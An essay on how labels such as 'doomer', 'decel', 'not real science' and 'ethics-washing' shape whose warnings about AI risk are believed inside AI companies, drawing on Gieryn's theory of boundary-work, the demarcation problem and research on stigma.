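# "Doomer", "decel", "not real science", "ethics-washing": how labels decide whose claims about AI risk count inside AI companies

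## The labels, where they came from, and who works in an AI company

"Doomer", "decel", "not real science" and "ethics-washing" are labels people use against one another in disputes over the dangers of AI. A doomer, in the usual hostile sense, is someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe or human extinction. A decel (short for "decelerationist") wants AI development slowed. People who say "not real science" mean that a warning about AI rests on speculation, and people who say "ethics-washing" mean that a company's ethics work improves its image without constraining it. Sociologists would call this boundary-work, Thomas Gieryn's term for drawing a line between science and everything else, which helps to decide whom others believe. This has practical consequences in AI companies, where employees disagree over whether a system is safe to train or release and somebody's judgement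 has to settle the question.

One such disagreement became public on Friday, 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid in his communications". The reason was still unclear a day later. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, described the leading early theory, which blamed the strain between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial success and linked it to a wider split between "accelerationists" and "doomers". The details they had were more ordinary. A person with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to commercialise products and how to reduce harm. The two reporters quoted nobody who called a colleague a doomer. They supplied the word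 themselves and used it loosely, since their main example was Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company that year.

### Who works in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do. Its research staff make the models more capable and judge each new one largely by what it can do that the last one could not. Product staff turn models into paid products, such as chatbots and coding tools, and answer for launch dates and customers. Safety staff look for harms, measure them and try to reduce them. Some provoke a model into dangerous behaviour before its release. Others work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend, or deal with bias and misuse under a title such as "responsible AI". Policy staff handle governments and draft the company's positions on regulation. Executives set the schedule and divide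 money and computing power among the other groups.

Executives answer to a board, and OpenAI's in 2023 was unusual. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to "safe" and "broadly beneficial" AI rather than to shareholders.

The groups overlap. Alignment researchers publish papers and train models, much as their colleagues in research do. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

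Suppose a new model is very good at finding security holes in software. Research staff will count that as a success, and product staff will think of customers who want their code checked. Safety staff will think of attackers using the same skill. Policy staff will ask which governments should hear about it first, and executives will wonder how soon a rival will have a model as good. They may all accept the same test scores, but they disagree about what will happen after release, which no test before release can fully settle, and about whether it would be worse to hold back a harmless model or release a harmful one.

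The case is close to a real one. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the AI company Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview of its model Mythos by the spring of 2026 and wanted to extend access to about 120, but the White House objected because the model was so good at developing cyberattacks. People inside a company can have the same argument, and when the evidence doesn't settle it, the standing of the person giving the warning starts to count.

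### "Doomer" and "boomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums about peak oil, among people who expected society to collapse once oil ran short. By 2018 users of the message board 4chan were drawing cartoon characters with names modelled on "boomer", including Doomer, a man in his twenties who had given up. Climate campaigners use the word for people who think it is too late to act. That sense fits the AI case badly, since many people called AI doomers campaign for regulation or do technical safety work, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the outcome was fixed.

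No single person seems to have coined the AI sense of "doomer". It spread in 2023, when chatbots brought the argument about extinction to a large public. Commentators sometimes pair it with "boomer", a person who expects an enormous boom from AI and wants to speed it up. "Boomer" is less insulting and has caught on less, and people usually say "accelerationist" instead.

One of the most prominent uses of the label "doomer" came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote on X in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He argued that the leading models scored about the same and kept overtaking one another, so no single system was pulling far ahead. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered most of the capability at a fraction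 of the cost, and start-ups were building specialised tools on top of the general models. The models also still needed people to prompt them and check their output, he wrote, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

Readers can check each of these claims, and opponents can answer them. The label also makes it easy to dismiss separate views together. Sacks used "doomer" for the forecast of a runaway superintelligence, and in the same post he dismissed "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" as equally overhyped. Many people hold one of these views without the other. Lichtenberg pointed to signs that AI was already disrupting the job market, including a survey that showed a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". Accurate or not, these figures have no bearing on the superintelligence forecast.

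By October Sacks was making a different charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in an essay quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks answered by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a firm bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks has also spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". In August a doomer had been someone who made bad predictions, but now the word meant someone who frightened the public on purpose, for gain. It is hard to be both at once, though a listener who has heard both charges may not notice.

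The "doomer" label soon lost influence in Washington. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". A little over a year later, after Mythos, the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to theirs. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that the doomer industrial complex now included a growing number of federal agencies.

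### Is "doomer" a fair name?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to use the word "doomer". Those who want to drop it argue that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely on today's evidence may think otherwise next year, but "a doomer" sounds like a member of a tribe, and everyone reasons worse once there are tribes. These critics also say that it is mostly opponents who use the word, often to mock, and that nobody agrees on what it means. Some speakers use it for people who put the chance of disaster above 80%, while others use it for anyone who thinks the risk is worth worrying about.

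People who defend "doomer" mainly argue that it is convenient. A real cluster of views exists, its holders spend a lot of money on a political programme, and other people need a name for them. Some people in safety circles around Berkeley call their friends doomers without malice, and the field's own shorthand for the probability of catastrophe is "p(doom)". The alternatives are poor. "AI safety" now covers people with quite different concerns, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, adopted the deliberately clumsy "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few others use. "AI pessimist" would include critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who is gloomy about AI but scathing about the extinction argument.

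People sympathetic to worries about AI risk also use the word "doomer". The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other worried researchers for *MIT Technology Review*, and wrote in the Obsolete newsletter post announcing the piece, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer". The word alone is therefore weak evidence of hostility, because whether it is hostile depends on who said it and to whom.

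### "Decel" and effective accelerationism

The origin of "decel" is clearer. It is a term from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose followers believe AI should progress as fast as possible. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, which aims to do the most good based on the best evidence, and many of whose members fear that AI could cause human extinction. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

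*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, sets out the theory behind e/acc. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that life does this well and intelligence does it better. On this view, markets are also a form of intelligence, because they move resources to where they will be used. A government that tries to steer technology from above relies on a crude model of a system too complex to predict, and it suppresses the variety that adaptation needs. It concludes that people should help the process along and stop trying to slow it. In a comment, a reader objected with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed the soil. The objection is a good one, because what nature tends to do doesn't determine what people should do.

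The notes end with counter-arguments to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most tasks. The short form "decel" does not appear in the notes, and it is unclear who coined it. It spread on social media among e/acc's followers, along with similar words such as "safetycel", which Studio Dirt defines as someone who advocates a safety-first approach. Both words share their ending with "incel", so they mock the person as well as describe the policy. Almost nobody seems to call themselves a decel. The word also lumps together positions that have little in common: wanting to delay one training run, wanting outside audits, and opposing economic growth as such.

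In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the best-known statement of acceleration, the investor Marc Andreessen declared a belief in "accelerationism" and argued that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, because people will die whom AI could have saved. He called such deaths "a form of murder". The argument works only if faster AI saves more lives than it takes, which the people called doomers dispute.

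Andreessen wrote that his enemies were "not bad people" but bad ideas. His list of those ideas, which 404 Media quoted, included "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Some of these are also the names of departments, so an employee on a trust-and-safety team could find her own job on the list.

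### "Not real science"

No one person invented the "not real science" complaint, and it comes in several versions that call for different answers. Calling a warning "speculative" means that the evidence for it is thin, and more evidence would help. Calling it "unfalsifiable" means that no possible event would count against it, and a prediction that could fail would answer that. Calling it "science fiction" describes where the belief came from without settling whether it is true.

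The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio makes the complaint at length in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), where he compares attending a conference on AGI risk to sitting through a service in someone else's church. He thinks the case for AGI's arrival rests on personal anecdote and on faith in scaling laws (the observed pattern that models improve with more data and computing power). He also thinks the fear persuades lawmakers because decades of science fiction have prepared them for it. He does not think the believers are frauds. He reports that many of them know their subject is speculative, which amounts to accepting a mild form of the charge, and want to get some useful policy out of it. Schneier on Security (2023) was harsher about "doomsayers" and called their concern with "hypothetical existential risks" a misguided bet.

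Part of Salvaggio's case is out of date. In October 2025 he described the machines as fragile and "hopelessly stupid", but within months American officials were treating Mythos as a threat to national security. Dangerous hacking ability is no longer a speculative harm, though extinction still is.

Sacks's version, that the doomers' predictions were wrong, fits poorly with the charge of unfalsifiability because it concedes that events could test those predictions. Andreessen claimed science for his own side. He professed belief in "the actual Scientific Method" and, in a passage that Fortune (2023) highlighted, attacked the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview". On that view, credentialed safety researchers are the ones outside science.

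People who doubt AGI can be stigmatised too. In the policy meetings that Salvaggio attends, they apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they are not, and he thinks the apology gains them credibility. He writes that "skeptic" is the worst thing one can be in the AI world. His evidence comes from conferences and policy conversations, and people in product meetings might well gain credibility by apologising for sounding like believers in AGI instead.

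### "Ethics-washing"

"Ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the word for a polluter's environmental advertising. It spread around 2018 and 2019, as technology companies published ethical principles and set up advisory boards. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped to write. "Safetywashing" extends the accusation to safety research. The accusation is usually aimed at the company, but it also affects employees, because if an ethics programme is only for show, so is the work of the people who run it. Critics who make this accusation want tighter limits on AI, whereas people who say "doomer" or "decel" generally want looser ones. In interview studies, some people who do ethics work inside companies have expressed the same suspicion.

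Critics who say "ethics-washing" think a company talks about harm to avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks Anthropic does so to obtain it. Listeners learn from either accusation to hear a company's safety warning as serving its own interest.

### Four settings of use

These labels affect the authority of safety staff most directly when one colleague calls another a doomer, in a meeting or a chat channel, while they are deciding whether to release something. This use is also the hardest to observe, because companies do not publish such conversations and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from repeating them.

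Executives use the labels in interviews and public posts, where they have to consider investors, customers and regulators. Their own staff read these remarks too and may draw conclusions about which worries are welcome. Former staff give the closest account of what people said at work, but they speak from memory, sometimes with a grievance, and usually through a journalist who picks the quotation. Remarks by outsiders such as investors, officials, critics and reporters are by far the easiest to trace, because they come with dates and exact wording.

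Most recorded uses of these labels come from executives, former staff and outsiders. Every use described above appears to come from an outsider. Sacks held a government post, Andreessen runs an investment firm, and Salvaggio is an independent critic. Outsiders can still have power over a company, since investors fund it and officials regulate it. But a post by Sacks is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI lost an argument because a colleague called them a doomer.

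Pseudonyms make it harder to tell who works in an AI company. The person posting as Beff Jezos was anonymous for a year and a half before he was identified as a former Google engineer. Some of the accounts that call safety researchers "decels" may belong to their colleagues.

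## Gieryn's theory of boundary-work

Anyone who says that a warning about AI is "not real science" assumes that a line separates science from everything else and that the warning is on the wrong side of it. Philosophers have long looked for that line, a search they call the demarcation problem, but none of their answers has won general agreement. Gieryn studied how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by doing so, rather than proposing another place for it.

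### The search for a fixed test

The most famous test comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. People appeal to this property, which he called falsifiability, knowingly or not, when they call predictions of an AI catastrophe "unfalsifiable". The sociologist Robert Merton thought that shared norms of behaviour, such as organised scepticism, set scientists apart.

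In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that every proposed test for separating science from non-science fails. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, go through his reasoning about falsifiability and add newer examples. If falsifiability is a necessary condition, nothing untestable counts as science. But physicists find it very hard to test the core claims of string theory, and palaeontologists can't rerun an extinction, yet few people would deny that both groups do science. If falsifiability is a sufficient condition, any testable theory counts, including the one behind the orgone box, which Wilhelm Reich devised in the 1930s to collect a healing life force. That theory can be tested by checking whether ill people who sit in the box recover. Laudan accepted the awkward consequence that creationism counts as science by Popper's standard, though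 bad science, because its claims are testable and false.

Laudan concluded that people should ask whether the evidence supports a belief, not whether the belief is scientific. He wanted to drop words like "pseudo-science" and "unscientific", which he called "hollow phrases" that only express feeling. Many of his colleagues came to agree with at least part of this. In a survey published in 1997, which Bárdos and Tuboly cite, 89% of 176 members of the American Philosophy of Science Association thought that no universal criterion separates science from non-science.

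Others think Laudan gave up too early. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci also rejects a single test, but he treats science as a family of activities that, like games, resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. He rates fields by how much empirical knowledge they have and how well theory organises it. Evolutionary biology rates high on both. Psychology has plenty of data but no theory that all psychologists accept. He considers string theory and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence speculative, borderline fields that may or may not become established science.

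Research on AI and human extinction would probably sit in that borderland too. Researchers have experiments on how models behave, but little tested theory linking those experiments to human extinction. If so, the extinction forecast can fairly be called speculative but not pseudoscience, since people in the borderland do not pretend to have results they lack.

Hardly any philosophers would defend astrology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) notes that philosophers agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria for separating science from pseudoscience. In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, Hansson (2025) argues that Popper's metaphor of demarcation has itself hampered the discussion. For most purposes the lack of agreed criteria does little harm, because a funder can reject an astrologer's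 grant application without a general theory. AI risk is harder because informed people disagree about it, so they would need the criteria that philosophers have not supplied.

### From the test to the practice

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that people distinguish science from other activities every day without a test for doing so. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. These decisions affect who gets jobs, money and credibility, so scientists have good reason to care how people make them.

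Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, treated demarcation as a practical problem for scientists. He defined boundary-work as their "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science", that is, to its methods, values, practitioners, body of knowledge and organisation, "for purposes of constructing a social boundary" that excludes some intellectual activities. The word "selected" is important because science has many features, some in tension with one another, and a scientist facing a rival will mention the ones the rival lacks.

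Gieryn's other main idea is about why scientists describe science as they do. Sociologists had two rival explanations of ideology. One, associated with Marx, was that groups use ideas as weapons to advance their interests. The other, associated with Talcott Parsons, was that ideas help people cope with conflicting demands on them. Gieryn used both. He argued that conflicting demands within science give scientists several honest ways to describe it, and that their interests influence which description they choose in a given situation.

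### John Tyndall against the church and the engineers

His main example is the physicist John Tyndall, who lectured to lay and scientific audiences at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century. Britain then had few paid posts for scientists. Tyndall wanted more, but two groups were in his way.

The Church had authority over beliefs about nature and power over what universities taught. When cattle plague or cholera struck, the government could ask the Church to call a national day of prayer, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited prayer. Tyndall supported a proposal to test whether prayer worked by directing the nation's prayers at one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious argument.

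Engineers and mechanics were a different problem because they had built the steam engine and the telegraph, many with little formal education. Many Britons concluded that industry could do without scientists. Tyndall met this attitude as the Board of Trade's scientific adviser on lighthouses, and he resigned in protest in 1882 after the Board followed the engineers instead of him.

Tyndall described science differently for each of these rivals. He stressed that science, unlike religion, is empirical, because scientists check their theories against observable facts and theologians resent being asked to. He also called science useful because it improves material life, while religion offers comfort and poetry. When he compared science with engineering, he stressed that science is theoretical. He told an audience in Glasgow that brewers had learned from experience how to make good beer but not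 why their methods worked, so they couldn't explain why a batch went sour. He also played down the usefulness of science here, saying that engineers wanted to make money while scientists wanted to know things, and that asking for the practical value of science was like asking for the practical value of the *Iliad*.

Gieryn explains why Tyndall needed this last argument. If science were only a source of industrial profit, the government could tell industrialists to pay for it, as Gladstone often did as prime minister. The promise of profit was also unlikely to persuade Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, to expand science teaching.

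By 1914 public spending on civil scientific research had reached £2 million, an unprecedented 3.6% of civil expenditure. Gieryn says that Tyndall's arguments "seem" to have helped, and he is right to be cautious, because industrial competition and the growth of the state could have raised the budget without them.

### The anatomists against the phrenologists

Phrenologists believed that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that they could judge a person's character from the bumps these organs raise on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the public regarded their leading advocate, George Combe, as a scientist, and the city's anatomists wanted to change that.

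Combe's critics complained that his religious and political ambitions spoiled his judgement, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. The philosopher William Hamilton pressed the second complaint by testing Combe's claim that the cerebellum, which Combe thought controlled sexual activity, is larger in men than in women. Hamilton measured it and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements did not matter.

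On expertise, Combe argued that the anatomists could not judge him fairly because they had already announced their contempt. He told audiences to observe nature for themselves and compared himself to Galileo and Newton, whom the experts of their day had also rejected. Hamilton answered that an untrained public could not follow the finer points. Each man claimed that his own view of who may judge was more scientific.

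The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down his request for a phrenological section. The physiologists nevertheless used some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, in their own science while still excluding Combe. Similarly, a company could adopt its safety staff's tests and training methods while giving no weight to their judgement about a release. Anyone who looked only at the methods would think the safety team had great influence.

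### The National Academy of Sciences and Soviet spies

Gieryn's third case was recent when he wrote. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons, and began to restrict what scientists could publish. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an engineering conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences, which represents the country's leading scientists, set up a panel that reported the following month.

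The panel separated basic research, which universities do to gain knowledge, from the application of that knowledge by industry and government. It argued that leaks of useful technology came almost entirely from the applied side, through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, so there was no case for restricting universities. But the panel also wanted more money for universities, so it argued that basic research is essential to American technology, including weapons. It noted that at the cutting edge of many fields the distinction between basic and applied work was "becoming less relevant".

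The two arguments are compatible, since basic knowledge can take years to become a product. Gieryn argues that the panel sharpened the boundary when it wanted to avoid controls and blurred it when it wanted funds.

### Three kinds of boundary-work

Gieryn derived three aims of boundary-work from these cases. In expansion, scientists claim ground that another profession holds, as Tyndall did with the clergy and the engineers. In expulsion, they shut out a rival who also claims to be a scientist, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as the anatomists did to Combe. Gieryn called this aim "monopolization" in 1983 and "expulsion" in later work. In the protection of autonomy, scientists keep outsiders from interfering with their work and blame others for its bad consequences, as the Academy's panel did.

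Gieryn noted that other professions also do boundary-work, and he expected specialties within science to do it against one another. So it is reasonable to look for boundary-work among the different kinds of staff in an AI company, who often have the same training.

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) shifted the emphasis from the ideology of scientists to contests over credibility. He asked why people believe scientists, and answered that it depends less on what happens in the laboratory than on what happens after a claim reaches a courtroom, a boardroom or a living room. People there can't repeat the experiment, so they decide whom to believe by finding where the speaker stands on something like a map, which separates science from faith, ideology and nonsense. Competing parties offer them different maps.

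The book also covers people outside science who help draw its boundaries. Its cases include the United States Congress, which twice debated whether social science belonged with natural science, and the cold fusion affair of 1989. That year, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Bárdos and Tuboly recount that the claim attracted millions of dollars in funding until other laboratories failed to reproduce the result. For a few weeks, journalists and politicians helped decide what counted as physics.

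The revision is important for disputes in AI companies because the people who settle them often did not do the research. An executive who must choose between a safety researcher and a product manager may be unable to check the researcher's experiment in time. The executive can still ask what kind of person is raising the alarm, and a label such as "doomer" supplies an answer.

### The AI labels on Gieryn's scheme

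"Not real science" is a case of expulsion, and the people who use it make many of the same arguments as Tyndall and the anatomists, whether or not they have read them. When Eryk Salvaggio compares a conference on artificial general intelligence to a church service, he sets science against faith as Tyndall did. Critics call predictions of doom unfalsifiable, as earlier critics did phrenology. "Ethics-washing" works in a similar way, but the boundary is around genuine ethics, and the critic places the company's programme outside it.

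Andreessen's complaint about credentialed experts is closer to Combe's position than to the anatomists'. Gieryn's cases give no reason to think that only cranks make this complaint, or that it usually works.

Safety staff practise expansion when they claim a say over decisions that other staff regard as their own. A product manager may think that the launch date of the model that finds security holes well is a commercial question. If a safety researcher answers that the date depends on what attackers could do with the model, the researcher has turned it into a technical question on which safety researchers are the experts. The researcher may well be right, but the claim still moves authority from one group to another, and the product manager is likely to notice. The e/acc notes make a bolder claim in the opposite direction, using physics to argue for what governments should leave alone.

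The label "decel" mostly protects developers' autonomy by marking people who want limits on AI development as opponents whom developers need not answer to. Developers also make an argument similar to the other half of the Academy's defence, which blamed whoever misuses the knowledge, when they say that the person who launches a cyberattack is responsible for it and the makers of the model are not.

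People on the safety side also draw lines against one another. Yudkowsky does this with the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", and a researcher who calls a colleague's project "safetywashing" is saying it isn't really safety research. Yudkowsky does not work for a frontier company, so his example shows how the wider safety community behaves but doesn't establish what company staff say to each other.

The scheme fits "decel" less well than it first appears to. Gieryn's definition concerns characteristics that people attribute to science, such as its methods and values, whereas "decel" describes what somebody wants. A researcher with excellent methods and papers in the best venues could still want a training run to wait six months. Combe could have tried to answer Hamilton with better measurements, but no measurement refutes the charge of wanting to go slower. People who call the researcher a decel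 are saying that the advice comes from a preference about speed and that the evidence was only an excuse for it.

"Doomer" can refer to a forecast, which evidence might support or undermine, or to a gloomy temperament, to which that evidence is irrelevant. Listeners can switch between the two meanings without noticing. Gieryn's theory helps with the first meaning but is of little use for the second.

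The speakers also differ from Gieryn's. His 1983 cases are about scientists who spoke for science in public, and neither Sacks nor Andreessen works as a scientist. His later book does include non-scientists, such as members of Congress, as mapmakers, but it too relies on disputes that left a public record, and arguments between colleagues rarely leave one.

### When a line starts to cost somebody something

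In *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences* (2002), Michèle Lamont and Virág Molnár distinguished symbolic boundaries from social ones, which helps explain why not every insult has consequences. A symbolic boundary is a distinction that people make in their heads and their talk, such as the one between serious engineers and doomers. A social boundary is a lasting difference in who gets resources and opportunities. Symbolic boundaries can turn into social ones, but Lamont and Molnár thought that this happens only when people widely agree on them.

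An engineer who jokes about "the decels on the third floor" has drawn a symbolic boundary. A social boundary exists if the people on the third floor get less computing power than comparable teams, or hear about a launch only after it has been decided. Showing that labels lower the authority of safety staff would require evidence of both boundaries, and evidence that the talk helped cause the unequal treatment. The treatment could easily come first. A team might lose its budget because a rival company released something impressive, and the joke might begin afterwards, when the team had less power to object.

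By this standard, the phrenology case is Gieryn's strongest. He could document both what the anatomists said and the chair, lecture halls and society section that Combe failed to get. But the anatomists also held posts at a prestigious medical school, so their words were not their only advantage. A label may do much more damage when the people using it have positions to give.

*Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations, and Organizations*, by Ann Langley and colleagues (2019), reviews research on how people at work create and shift the boundaries between them. It distinguishes three forms. In competitive boundary work, the kind Gieryn described, a group defends or extends its territory to gain an advantage. In collaborative boundary work, people soften or work around a boundary to get a job done together. In configurational boundary work, people arrange the boundaries of others, for instance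 when managers decide which groups share a team, a budget or a meeting.

All three forms are plausible in an AI company. Safety and research staff who train a model together have good reason to play down the difference between them, and a colleague who called the safety people doomers would make the joint work harder. The configurational form matters most for authority. An executive can change the safety team's standing without using a label, by moving the team into the product division or requiring its signature before a release, and someone who studied only labels could miss that decision. Occupations that advise on other people's decisions, such as risk managers in banks, depend heavily on such arrangements.

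*Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) examines such distinctions through interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors who work on AI in New York. The interviewees set their work apart from that of the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, whom they saw as selling excitement. But they drew on the same vision of AI's power to transform the world, and also profited from it. The interviews suggest that the distinction made the New York scene look legitimate, gave investment there a moral value, and supported a different sense of time and urgency in the work.

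This study of symbolic boundaries suggests that a label need not mark a deep difference of belief. The New Yorkers agreed with the hype-beasts about a great deal. An engineer who calls a colleague a doomer may also agree that AI will soon be enormously powerful, and may be using the word mainly to show investors or managers that he is the practical one. But the study is limited evidence about safety staff. People use "hype-beast" to accuse someone of promising too much, not to discredit a warning. The interviewees were talking to researchers about people on the other side of the country, with no release decision at stake, and the interviews can't show whether anyone in San Francisco lost money or an argument because of the label.

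### Can the theory tell who is right?

Gieryn analyses the anatomists and the phrenologists in the same way. Each side had interests and chose a description of science that served them, and one side prevailed. Sociologists of science favour this even-handedness because it stops them from explaining the winners' views by their truth and the losers' views by their psychology. But it also leaves the theory unable to judge who was right. Gieryn's account of why Combe lost would be the same even if bumps on the skull did reveal character. The theory can likewise describe how Sacks and Yudkowsky each try to win an audience, but it would describe them the same way whether or not humanity was in danger.

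Critics of the theory can go further and argue that if calling something unscientific is always a bid for authority, then even sound criticism starts to look like an attempt to gain power. A safety researcher who points out that a colleague's test is badly designed would be doing the same thing as someone who shouts "doomer". A person tired of criticism could use the theory to dismiss all of it as a bid for control.

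Gieryn anticipated part of this objection. He argued that no one could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied, and both theoretical and empirical. He thought that treating their descriptions as tricks would mean imagining a gullible public and a wholly cynical profession. So people can do boundary-work while sincerely believing what they say.

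A better defence than sincerity is that a critic's interest in the outcome has no bearing on whether the criticism is true. Hamilton's allies had reputations to protect, but his measurements still contradicted Combe. The theory explains why someone chose to raise a point in public and what they stood to gain from it, but the point itself still needs checking in the ordinary way. The theory does not distinguish Hamilton from the writer in the *Edinburgh Review* who in 1803 called phrenology "trash, despicable trumpery". Both were doing boundary-work, but only Hamilton gave Combe something he could answer. Telling a fair criticism from a smear requires a separate test of the reasons that come with the label.

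The same goes for people who are labeled. Combe took his rejection by experts as a sign that he resembled Galileo. Safety researchers repeat his mistake when they treat being called a "doomer" as proof that they have said something important.

*Scientific Demarcation And Metascience* (2006), a conference paper on the rhetoric of science, objects more sharply to Gieryn's tolerance. It argues that Tyndall told his listeners half of the truth on each occasion. If he had told them that science is both theoretical and practical, he could not have separated it completely from either religion or engineering, so the contrast worked only because he hid the ambivalence that Gieryn uses to excuse him. This seems right, because a speaker can mislead people with true statements, and listeners who heard only one of the lectures had no way to know what was missing.

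The paper also argues that descriptions of science made for one dispute can affect later ones. In 1998 the National Academy of Sciences published a book to help teachers defend evolution against religious objections. It presented scientific theories as explanations so well supported that scientists no longer question them. That is a good answer to someone who says evolution is "just a theory". But in 2001 the Academy issued a report on climate change, where the science involved probabilities and open questions. Readers who had learned at school that real science is certain might reasonably have concluded that climate science was not real science. The paper does not test this on readers, so the effect is a conjecture, though a believable one.

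The conjecture applies to both sides of the AI dispute. If a company counts only harms that have already been demonstrated as scientific, it excludes both the extinction forecast and the forecast that faster AI will save many lives, which is the basis of Andreessen's case against slowing down. Safety staff face a similar trap. They can gain standing by presenting their evaluations as hard measurement, unlike the speculation of the doomers outside, but they will then find it harder to be believed when they have a serious worry about a model that no existing test can measure.

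## How a label changes who is believed

A label affects authority only if listeners act on it, whether people use it to expel a rival, claim authority in a new area or keep outsiders from interfering. Suppose a safety researcher tells a meeting that a new model will help attackers more than the company's tests suggest, and somebody remarks that she has always been a doomer. Her colleagues may then give the warning less weight. They may also expect her to prove that the model is dangerous, when before the remark they expected the product team to show that it was safe. Nobody invites her to the next meeting, or she comes and says nothing, and the company releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

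A label can change a decision in several steps. Someone makes a claim, colleagues label her, they find her less credible, the burden of proof shifts, she is excluded or stays silent, and the company decides differently. Any step can fail to lead to the next. Colleagues may call her a doomer and still take the warning seriously, or they may discount it but would have shipped the model anyway. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the next. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that online debate has turned to name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", which shows that people label speakers online but not that any later step follows.

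### What it takes to stigmatise someone

In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001) tried to define "stigma" more precisely, because researchers had used the word for anything from a mark of disgrace to a stereotype. On their definition, stigma exists when people label a difference, link the label to undesirable traits and separate "us" from "them", and those labelled also lose status and suffer discrimination. The people doing the labelling must have enough power to make all this happen. Link and Phelan prefer "label" to "mark" or "attribute" because other people attach a label, and it may be false, as it was for women whose neighbours called them witches.

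Most differences between people never acquire a label that matters. Colleagues notice an engineer's opinion about human extinction, unlike her taste in food, because it bears on what the company releases. A label also needs a stereotype behind it to affect how people treat someone. Link and Phelan describe an experiment in which people who thought mental patients were dangerous reacted badly to someone described as a former mental patient, but that belief had no effect when the person was described as a former back-pain patient. By analogy, calling a colleague a doomer should have little effect in a team that has no fixed idea of what doomers are like.

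Grammar can mark the separation between "us" and "them". Link and Phelan observe that people say someone *has* cancer but *is* a schizophrenic. People who object to "doomer" because it turns a belief into an identity make much the same point.

Status loss is harder to see. Link and Phelan draw on studies of small groups in which men and white people talked more, had their ideas accepted more readily and became leaders more often, even when sex and race had no bearing on the task. The inequality built up through interruptions, nods and who got to speak, so participants had trouble naming any single event that caused it. A safety researcher who lost standing this way might not be able to say when it happened.

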